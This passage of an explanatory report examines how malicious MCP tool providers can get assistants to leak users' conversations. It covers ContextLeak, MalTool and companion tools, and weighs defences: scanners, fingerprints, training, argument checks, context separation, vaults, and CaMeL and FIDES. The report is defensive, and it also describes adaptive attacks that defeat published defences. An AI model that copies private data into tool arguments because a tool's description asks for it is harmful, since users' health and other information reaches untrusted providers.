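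Cisco's scanner could therefore save a registry a lot of work. Suppose a registry has 10,000 tools, each in its own repository, and ten of them send their arguments to an attacker. If the scanner performed as it did on the altered tools, it would catch about nine. It flagged seven of the 1,147 benign repositories by mistake, so it would also flag about 60 benign tools. The registry's staff would inspect about 70 tools instead of 10,000.

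Those figures may not hold against a careful attacker. The researchers made their tools different from one another, but they didn't keep revising them to get past the scanners. Cisco's scanner is publicly available, so an attacker can keep rewriting a tool until it passes.

The scanner's performance also depended on what the tool did. It missed 99% of the purely malicious tools that saved their arguments to a local file for later theft, but only 9.5% of the real tools altered to do the same. Hu and colleagues suggest that some code looks harmless by itself but out of place in a tool with another purpose. For example, code that saves every request to a file might look suspicious in a currency converter but not in a program meant for saving text.

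### Why neither kind of scanner is enough

The harm in MalTool's programs is in their code, so a text scanner can miss it completely, and the programs don't need a persuasive description. With ContextLeak's tools, the model sends the conversation in an ordinary call. This takes no unusual code, so a code scanner can miss the attack.

Hu and colleagues recommend analysing a tool's text and code together to find differences between what it claims to do and what it does. If the weather tool asked for the user's medical background "for accuracy" but its code never used that information in the forecast, the mismatch would be a good reason to reject the tool.

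That comparison requires the source code, which the provider of a remote tool can keep private. Even if the provider published its code, a reviewer couldn't tell whether the server was running it. The code might also look innocent, since many honest services log the requests they receive. The important difference is whether the provider later reads the stored conversations, which the code may not show.

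A reviewer can still test a remote tool from the outside. They can connect it to an assistant, invent a user who mentions an illness, ask about the weather and read the arguments the model writes for the tool. Jia and colleagues used a similar method to measure their attack, so it should reveal a tool that collects conversations on every call. The test could miss a tool that collects them only when triggered, or one whose provider sends reviewers a harmless definition.

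### Fingerprints of approved definitions

A host application can detect a changed definition by keeping a fingerprint of the approved one. The fingerprint is a short string that a standard function, called a hash, calculates from the text. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing even one letter gives a very different one.

Suppose the woman in New York approves a weather tool that requires only a city, and the host application stores 4c81 as the fingerprint of the tool's definition. (Real fingerprints are much longer.) A month later, the provider adds a request for the user's health background. The host application loads the new definition and calculates its fingerprint, b07e, which doesn't match the stored one. It can then block the tool until she has compared the old text with the new.

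The fingerprint has to cover the whole definition, including parameter names and default values. If it covered only the main description, the provider could put the new request in a parameter's name.

The host application also has to make the comparison every time it loads a definition. The November 2025 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) lets a server announce that its tools have changed, after which the client requests the new list. A dishonest provider could skip the announcement. Under the July 2026 version, a client can reuse a stored list for as long as the server permits, according to the release candidate post (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Until the client loads the list again, the model keeps reading the old text, so a new request can't reach it through the definition.

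A matching fingerprint shows only that the definition hasn't changed. If the woman approved a malicious definition, it will still match every time. The fingerprint also doesn't cover what the tool returns. Kosman's calculator asked for a private key in a false error message, so its harmless definition would never need to change.

Honest providers also change their definitions, to fix mistakes or add features. If the host application asks the user to approve every small correction, she may start approving changes without reading them. Showing only the words that changed would make each decision quicker, though she would still have to judge whether a new request was reasonable.

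A digital signature shows who published a tool's definition. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) includes this kind of cryptographic proof of origin in its survey of MCP defences. A signature can stop a stranger from passing off a tool as a well-known company's, but a dishonest provider can sign its own malicious definition.

### Vetting publishers and their claims

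Checking who publishes a tool would have helped with postmark-mcp, the package that copied users' emails. A registry that required proof of a link to Postmark could have rejected the package before its publisher added the malicious line.

A publisher's record is weaker evidence, because the attackers behind postmark-mcp and the skills.sh copies began with harmless versions. A registry therefore has to review each update as well as the first release. Practical DevSecOps, a training company, advises organisations to allow only approved servers and to pin the version they use. Pinning gives reviewers time to examine an update to a local tool, but it doesn't stop a remote provider from changing its server.

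Since March 2025, providers have been able to attach labels called annotations to their tools. One label indicates that a tool only reads data, and another indicates whether it interacts with the outside world. A host application might skip the approval dialog for a trusted provider's tool if the tool is labeled "read-only".

Stacklok, which sells software for managing MCP servers, suggests that a registry could check these labels against the source code, for example by confirming that a tool labeled read-only never writes anything. Without such a check, a server can label its tools falsely. A March post from Model Context Protocol (2026) gives the example of a tool labeled read-only that deletes the user's files.

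A tool that steals conversations might truthfully be labeled "read-only". The label describes a tool's effect on its surroundings, and such a tool can leave the user's files, calendar and email unchanged while it collects the conversation through the arguments the model sends it. If a host application skipped approval for the tool, the user would lose the last chance to see what the model was sending.

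According to the same post, no MCP client yet shows annotations in its approval dialogs, and most clients trust any server the user has installed. Developers have proposed five additions, including labels for secret or sensitive data. GitHub and OpenAI staff wrote one of the proposals together after running into gaps in their own products. The post recommends network controls or sandboxing for anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool can't send data out, because labels can't guarantee that.

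### What the protocol asks of each side

The protocol's strictest requirements apply to servers, whose providers may be the people a user has most reason to distrust. A malicious provider will ignore these requirements. In its first version, from November 2024, Model Context Protocol (2024) said that servers "MUST" validate inputs, control access, limit how often clients call their tools and clean up the outputs. It said only that clients "SHOULD" ask users to confirm sensitive operations and check a tool's results before giving them to the model.

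The overview in a June 2026 draft of the Model Context Protocol specification says that a host application must get the user's explicit consent before it exposes their data to a server and before it calls any tool. This is not a formal requirement, because the document gives "must" its technical meaning only in capital letters, and the overview uses lower case here. The draft also states that the protocol "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and leaves that work to developers.

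It's also unclear what counts as consent. The woman in New York agreed to use a weather tool, and she might have ticked a box that allowed her assistant to call it without asking. Neither decision gives the assistant permission to send the provider her remark about lupus. The draft says users should understand all access to their data, which seems inconsistent with treating installation as permission for everything that follows.

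Adversa AI's *Top MCP security resources* (2026) describes the July 2026 revision as largely a tightening of authorisation, the process by which a client proves that it has permission to use a server. For example, a client can no longer reuse credentials from one authorisation service with another, according to Model Context Protocol's announcement. Such changes make it harder for an attacker to steal or misuse a login, but they don't affect a dishonest weather company that runs its own server, issues valid credentials and requests too much data.

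Governments and industry groups have also started to publish advice. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), an information sheet from the US National Security Agency, says that assistants connected through MCP bring risks that established defences don't adequately address. It names implicit trust and assistants' ability to call new tools while running. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, sorts almost forty threats into twelve categories and proposes protections for each. Organisations can use both documents to decide which tools to allow, but neither document can force a provider to collect less data.

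### Directory rules and data protection law

The company that runs a directory can enforce its own rules. For example, OpenAI bans overly broad data requests, so a reviewer can reject a tool without deciding whether its description is a prompt injection or its provider has bad intentions. ContextLeak's descriptions might get past four scanners and still break these rules. But a directory's rules cover only the tools listed in it.

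In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation applies to tool providers no matter where people find their tools. It distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data for the controller and must follow its instructions.

A tool provider can be a controller or a processor. If a clinic in Dublin pays a company to check its letters to patients, the clinic is normally the controller and the company is its processor. The clinic must choose a company that can protect the letters, and it must sign a contract that limits what the company may do with them. If the company uses the letters for its own marketing, it becomes a controller for that use and is responsible for it. A weather company that offers a tool to the public and decides what data to collect is normally a controller from the start.

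Under the rule of data minimisation, a controller may collect only the personal data it needs for its stated purpose. A weather company needs the user's location to give her a forecast, but it doesn't need to know about her illnesses. Health information also has extra protection, and the company would usually need the user's explicit consent to use it. A parameter described as "background needed for accuracy" would be a poor way to get that consent, because the user may never see the description and couldn't tell from it what she was agreeing to share.

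The law also covers data that a model sends without being tricked by the provider. If an assistant adds a remark about lupus to an ordinary weather request, the provider has no good reason to keep the remark, even though it didn't ask for it. An honest provider should therefore design its tool to accept as little data as possible and delete whatever the tool doesn't need.

Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking these principles. Such fines give an established company a strong reason to limit what its tools collect. They are less of a threat to someone who publishes a tool under a false name, and they can't undo a leak once the provider has read the conversation.

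## Can the system limit what a tool receives?

If a malicious tool gets past the scanners and reviewers, the host application can still limit what the tool's provider receives. Suppose the woman in New York has installed a malicious weather tool and mentioned her lupus in the conversation. The developers of her assistant can try to keep that remark from the provider in several ways, but each leaves something exposed.

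| Defence | How it limits the data | What can still reach the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model | The model ignores planted instructions | Anything in the context, when the training fails |
| Checking arguments | A program or a second model blocks or removes excess data | Data that seems to suit the task |
| Separating contexts | The model that writes the arguments reads only part of the context | Anything in that part |
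| Credential vault | A program outside the model adds passwords and keys | The conversation |
| Information-flow control | Ordinary code compares the recipient with a list of permitted readers | Data that the list allows, and hints from the pattern of calls |

### Training the model to resist

StruQ trains a model on requests that use reserved markers to separate the user's instruction from data. Some examples have instructions planted in the data, and the model is trained to answer as if those instructions weren't there. SecAlign gives the model two answers to a request with a planted instruction, one that follows the user and one that follows the planted instruction, and trains it to prefer the first. Meta-SecAlign is a later version of SecAlign. Instruction hierarchy training teaches a model to rank more than two sources.

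In ContextLeak's prompt test, StruQ and SecAlign made Llama-3-8B choose the malicious tool far less often, while Meta-SecAlign made almost no difference. Jia and colleagues also measured how much the model copied once it had chosen the tool. Multiplying the selection rate by the share copied gives a rough measure of how much reached the provider across all users, with 1 meaning a perfect copy every time.

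| Version of Llama-3-8B | User's prompt | Conversation | Tool list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| StruQ | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| SecAlign | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Meta-SecAlign | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

StruQ and SecAlign stopped most of the leak but made ordinary tool use somewhat worse, and the original model used tools too poorly for the test to provide much evidence about current assistants. *PromptArmor* (2025), the paper that describes one of the detectors that missed ContextLeak, left SecAlign out of its comparison because models trained that way did poorly on AgentDojo even without an attack. AgentDojo is a widely used benchmark in which an assistant does simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks using data that contains planted instructions meant to divert it.

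### Attackers who adapt

Jia and colleagues practised their attack on a model without these defences. An attacker who knows which defence a model has can practise on a model with that defence.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attacks adapted to them. In one method, a language model proposes variations on an attack, the researchers run each one against the defended system and score it, and the model then proposes new variations based on the best. Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported that attacks from AgentDojo's fixed set succeeded 2% of the time, but the adapted attack succeeded 96% of the time. Attacks on StruQ succeeded in every case the researchers tried, although the goal was only to make the model print a chosen phrase.

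Other kinds of defence did no better. The attack success rate against Spotlighting, which uses markers to help the model tell trusted text from untrusted text, rose from about 1% to more than 95%. PromptGuard, a detector that ContextLeak also evaded, missed more than 90% of attacks. The researchers also ran a contest with over 500 participants, who between them succeeded in all of a selected set of scenarios. The automated search succeeded in 69% of those scenarios.

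Nasr and colleagues made their attacks easier by putting no tight limit on computing power and, in the detector tests, by letting their search use the detector's confidence score, which a commercial product might not reveal. They also measured whether planted instructions worked, not how much private text left the system. But a tool provider is well placed to adapt its attacks, because it can practise on its own copy of the assistant. Jia and colleagues needed only one graphics processor to do this.

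A low success rate on a fixed list of attacks therefore shows only that a model resists those attacks. That resistance may still be useful, since many attackers won't put in this much work, but the host application shouldn't rely on it to protect a medical history.

### Checking the arguments

The host application can also check what the model has written before sending it to the tool. The simplest check restricts a parameter to a narrow type. If the weather tool's location must be a five-digit zip code, ordinary code can reject anything else, including a sentence about lupus.

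A field with *n* possible values can carry at most log₂ *n* bits of information. A yes-or-no field can carry at most one bit, and a five-digit code about 17 bits. Free text has no such limit unless the host application restricts its length.

Even a yes-or-no field can carry a sensitive fact, such as whether the user has an autoimmune disease. The provider also writes the parameter list, and a dishonest provider will declare its field as free text. Narrow field types therefore protect the user only if someone other than the provider, such as the host application's developer or the user's employer, decides what each tool may receive.

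When an argument is free text, a program could compare it with the conversation and stop any call that repeats a long stretch. That might catch many of ContextLeak's copies, which were often almost exact. It would miss text that the model had reworded or encoded, and it would wrongly stop calls to tools that need the user's words, such as translation tools. Jia and colleagues mention checking arguments as a possible defence but didn't test it. They warn that a strict filter could break legitimate tools.

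Filtering can be harmful as well as inconvenient. If a filter removed "lupus" from a question to a tool that checks for drug interactions, the tool might return advice that is wrong for the woman.

### A second model as reviewer

A second model can judge whether the task needs the data a tool would receive. Li and colleagues tried this against companion tools they had built, which are presented as preparing a legitimate tool's input or checking its output. They used their own version of an earlier defence, AirGap, in which the second model reads the user's request and the arguments proposed for the tool call, then removes whatever seems unnecessary.

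They tested three other defences in the same way. A tool filter asked a model to discard unnecessary tools before starting the task. Spotlighting put markers around tool responses, and an injection detector checked those responses for planted instructions. They randomly chose ten honest tools that companions had already exploited and made five attempts on each, both with the companion running before the honest tool and with it running afterwards. The table shows how often the companion obtained its target data.

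| Defence | Companion ran before | Companion ran after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 46% |
| AirGap | 55% | 44% |
| Tool filter | 51% | 61% |
| Spotlighting | 59% | 40% |
| Injection detector | 50% | 61% |

None of the defences clearly reduced the theft. With only ten tools, differences of about ten percentage points could be due to chance, so the higher figures don't show that a defence increased the theft.

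AirGap failed because the companions requested data that suited the task. If a user wants the nearest airport, a reviewer has little reason to remove an address from the data sent to a tool described as checking locations. Spotlighting and the detector failed because they examined what the companions returned, which was ordinary data. The persuasive text was in the companions' descriptions.

The tool filter removed many companions, and Li and colleagues considered it the most effective of the four. But it sometimes removed the honest tool too. In one case it removed a search engine from a task about share prices, apparently because it classified the tool as unnecessary for the task. A companion could also get past the filter if its description included a claim that it was necessary.

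The same kind of filter had performed much better on AgentDojo, where it cut successful attacks from 152 to 20 in a 2025 comparison by Microsoft researchers. Those attacks used text planted in retrieved data, often to make the model call tools unrelated to the user's task. A companion tool is harder to filter out because it is presented as helping with that task.

A reviewer might do better with less plausible requests, such as a weather tool's request for a whole conversation, but Li and colleagues didn't test that case. An attacker could also refine an attack by testing it against the reviewer. Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON, a defence that runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the second run produces the same tool calls, MELON attributes them to planted text. Their search for a working attack succeeded 76% of the time without using knowledge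 of this method, and 95% once they made the planted instruction apply only in the first run.

### Giving each tool less of the context

A model can't include the woman's remark in a tool call if it never receives the remark. The host application could have a separate model write the call and give that model only her latest question, her location and the weather tool's definition. The provider could still ask for her medical background in the tool's description, but the model would have none to send.

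Deciding what to include is difficult. If the user said earlier that she was flying to Boston, a model that reads only "Is it cloudy outside?" will look up New York. The system has to include her message about Boston and leave out the one about lupus. If a model chooses the messages after reading the provider's description, the provider can try to influence that model too.

IsolateGPT, a system that Li and colleagues tested, runs each tool in its own compartment and asks the user before one tool receives another's data. A planning model still reads all the tool descriptions to decide which tools to use. In the test, a user wanted to compare fares from two ride services, and the researchers added a companion tool that claimed to work out the tax and tip on one service's fares. The planner, which used GPT-4o, placed the companion tool right after that service in all ten runs. IsolateGPT then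 depends on the user to refuse the data transfer, but a request to pass a fare to a fare calculator would seem reasonable to most people.

ACE, the other system they tested, plans before reading any tool's description. It uses only the user's request to write a list of steps, such as "estimate the fare for this trip", then matches each step to the installed tool with the most similar description. A provider can't add a step to that plan, but it can write a description that resembles a likely step. The researchers' imitation of a fare tool matched the step better than the real tool did, so ACE always chose it. The imitation's provider would learn the route, though ACE's restrictions on data types might prevent it from receiving much of the user's other data.

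The demonstrations show that a provider can get into both systems, but each used a single task, so they don't show how much private data it could collect there.

### Keeping credentials out of the context

Passwords and keys are easier to keep from the model than conversations are, because the model rarely needs to read them. Another program can supply the key that a service requires to accept the model's request.

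*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi et al., 2026) describes a vault that adds API keys to requests after they leave the environment where the model's code runs. The model names a connector, such as the one for GitHub, and the vault looks up the matching key. Each key belongs to one web address, and the vault should never send it anywhere else.

The researchers tested the vault on 27 September 2026. They ran code in the environment that the model uses and searched for keys in its settings, its files and the requests it prepared. They also sent requests to three services that return a copy of whatever they receive, which would reveal any key the vault had attached by mistake. To check that the system worked, they made a request to GitHub that needed a key. GitHub accepted it, although the code contained no key. A request to OpenAI's service failed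 because the test had no connector for it.

All 16 security probes gave the expected result. One connector, for a source of economic data, didn't work because the vault put the key in the request's header and the service expected it in the web address. No key leaked as a result.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. The researchers work for Corvic, the company that makes the vault, and they say the study is small and is not a certification. They didn't test redirected requests or what happens when an attacker controls an address that the vault trusts.

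A vault would stop some of the thefts described earlier. If a vault had held the private key that Kosman's calculator requested, the model could not have copied it. The weather provider would receive only the key for its own service. But a vault can't protect the woman's remark about lupus, which has to be in the conversation because she wants the assistant to use it. A vault also doesn't limit what the assistant can do with a key. Kenney and colleagues point out that a key with permission to delete files still has that permission when the model can't read it.

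### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and has ordinary code check the label before the data leaves. Researchers had used the idea in other software for decades before two 2025 systems, CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES, applied it to assistants that use tools.

Suppose the woman asks her assistant to find the latest letter from her clinic and confirm the appointment in it. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes a sequence that would go like this:

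1. A planning model reads her request and writes a short program to fetch the letter, find the date and send the clinic a confirmation.
2. A separate piece of software, the interpreter, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores the letter as a variable, so the planning model never reads it.
3. A second model, which can't call tools, reads the letter and returns the date.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with the people or services that may read it.
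5. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks those labels against a set of rules.

An instruction hidden in the letter could make the second model return the wrong date, but it couldn't add a step to the program. If a planted instruction changed a message's recipient address, an example given in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), the label check could still stop the message.

### How FIDES decides whether to send

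Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built FIDES to plan one step at a time instead of writing the whole program first. Each value has a label for whether its source is trusted and another for who may read it. If *S* is the set of people and services that may read a value and *R* is the set that would receive it, the host application sends the value only when

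R ⊆ S,

which means that every recipient must be on the list of permitted readers.

When the assistant combines two values, only readers allowed to read both may receive the result. If the woman and her clinic may read a letter, and the woman and her husband may read a calendar entry, only she may read a summary of the two.

Costa and colleagues worked out an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients. The permitted readers of the clinic's letter are the woman and the clinic. Suppose the assistant tries to send the letter to the clinic's booking tool, and the weather tool's description also leads it to put the letter in that tool's "background" field.

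| | Booking tool | Weather tool |
|---|---|---|
| Data in the argument | The letter | The letter |
| Permitted readers (*S*) | The woman, the clinic | The woman, the clinic |
| Recipient (*R*) | The clinic | The weather company |
| Result | The call goes ahead | The host application blocks the call |

The model can't influence the last step, so a more persuasive description wouldn't help the weather company. The host application notifies the model that the call was blocked, and the model can try again with only the city.

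That second attempt works because FIDES, like CaMeL, can keep the letter in a variable, which the planning model refers to by name without reading the text. If the model had read the letter, the system would have to treat anything the model wrote afterwards as possibly containing part of the letter, and would block even "New York".

A second rule lets FIDES refuse an important action, such as a bank transfer, if untrusted text influenced the decision to take it. The rule can be looser for a message. The decision to send it and the choice of recipient must come from trusted text, but the message itself may include untrusted material such as the letter.

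Sometimes the assistant can't plan without knowing what a document contains, such as when the user asks it to create a calendar entry only if one of her emails proposes a meeting. FIDES can have a separate model read the emails and return only yes or no. That answer leaves almost no room for a planted instruction, so the rules can allow the planning model to read it.

### What the protection costs

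Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's 97 tasks. They counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary assistant with no label checks, and none against FIDES with the checks on. Adding the same checks to the ordinary assistant also stopped every attack, but the assistant then failed many more of its tasks.

| Tasks completed without an attack | Ordinary assistant, no checks | Ordinary assistant with checks | FIDES with checks |
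|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

Averaged over the four settings, completion fell from about 84% for the unprotected assistant to 50% for FIDES with checks, a loss the researchers call modest. Some of those failures are intended, because several banking tasks involve reading a file and following the instructions in it, which the trust rule forbids. In other cases, GPT-4o confused variable names or made an unnecessary call. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, completed 68% of the travel tasks with the checks on, compared with GPT-4o's 41%, so current models may lose less.

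*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks and completed about as many tasks as an undefended assistant. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested newer models with CaMeL and a similar defence called DRIFT, and found less favourable results for task completion. In the nine combinations with clear results, attacks succeeded at most 6.4% of the time, but the assistants completed between 26% and 67% of their tasks when nobody was attacking.

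CaMeL also takes more computation. According to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the median AgentDojo task used 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output text with CaMeL as without a defence, the largest increase among the methods compared. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL much slower than filters and warning prompts. The planning model has to write a program, sometimes rewrite it after an error, and call the second model whenever it needs something from a document. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that CaMeL will complete more tasks as models get better at planning and writing code.

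### What changes when the provider is the attacker

These benchmark results don't cover malicious tool providers. AgentDojo's planted instructions are in emails, files and web pages, and Costa and colleagues assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy. Li and colleagues argue, but didn't test, that CaMeL's planning model also reads every tool's description and so could include a malicious tool in the program it writes.

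If a host application labeled tool descriptions as untrusted instead, the strict version of the trust rule would block every important action, because the planning model reads all the descriptions before it acts.

The rule about permitted readers is more useful here because it applies no matter what persuaded the model. But it depends on having the right labels, and a conversation with an assistant has no list of recipients as an email does. By default, Costa and colleagues label the user's own messages as trusted and public. Under that default, FIDES would protect the clinic's letter but would let the assistant send the woman's typed remark about lupus to anyone.

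The researchers note that a developer can choose other labels. If the host application marked the whole conversation as private, the weather company couldn't receive the remark. It couldn't receive "New York" either, because the planning model would have read the conversation before writing it. One solution is to have a separate model read the conversation and return only a city from a fixed list, with a rule that lets the weather company receive that city. FIDES's design allows such restricted output, but Costa and colleagues left it out of their tests because few AgentDojo tasks needed it.

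Data can also leave by routes that the checks don't cover. Suppose the assistant calls a service for sun-protection advice only when a patient's letter mentions lupus. The call might contain only a city, but the service could learn about the illness from receiving it. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES doesn't prevent this. To prevent it, the system would have to stop calling outside tools once it had read anything secret, which would make most assistants useless.

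FIDES's standard rules also treat the answer shown to the user as harmless. That isn't safe in an interface that loads outside images automatically, as LeChat's did in 2024. The developer would have to either check the answer too or block the images.

### When the provider may receive the field

A list of permitted readers can keep the clinic's letter from the weather company. It helps less when the provider is allowed to receive something in the field. If the rule lets the weather company receive "location", and nothing marks the woman's remark as private, the model can write "New York, user has lupus" and the system will allow the call.

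The policy therefore has to limit what the field may contain. For some tools this is easy:

- A weather tool can receive a city from a fixed list.
- A tool that checks a calendar for clashes can receive the start and end of each appointment without its title, so it never learns that one of them is with a lupus specialist.
- A tool that checks for interactions between medicines can receive the names of medicines and illnesses from a standard medical list, with no space for anything else the user said.

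Even with these limits, the medicine tool would still receive the woman's lupus diagnosis, which it needs but could misuse. It would also miss any detail that isn't on the list, such as that she takes her tablets only in summer.

A translation tool has to accept free text, so its input can't be restricted to a fixed list of values. The host application can still control where the text comes from. If a user selects a paragraph and asks for a translation, ordinary code can copy that paragraph into the argument without letting the model write it. The provider then can't use the tool's description to make the model add the user's earlier messages to the call, although the provider still receives everything in the selected paragraph.
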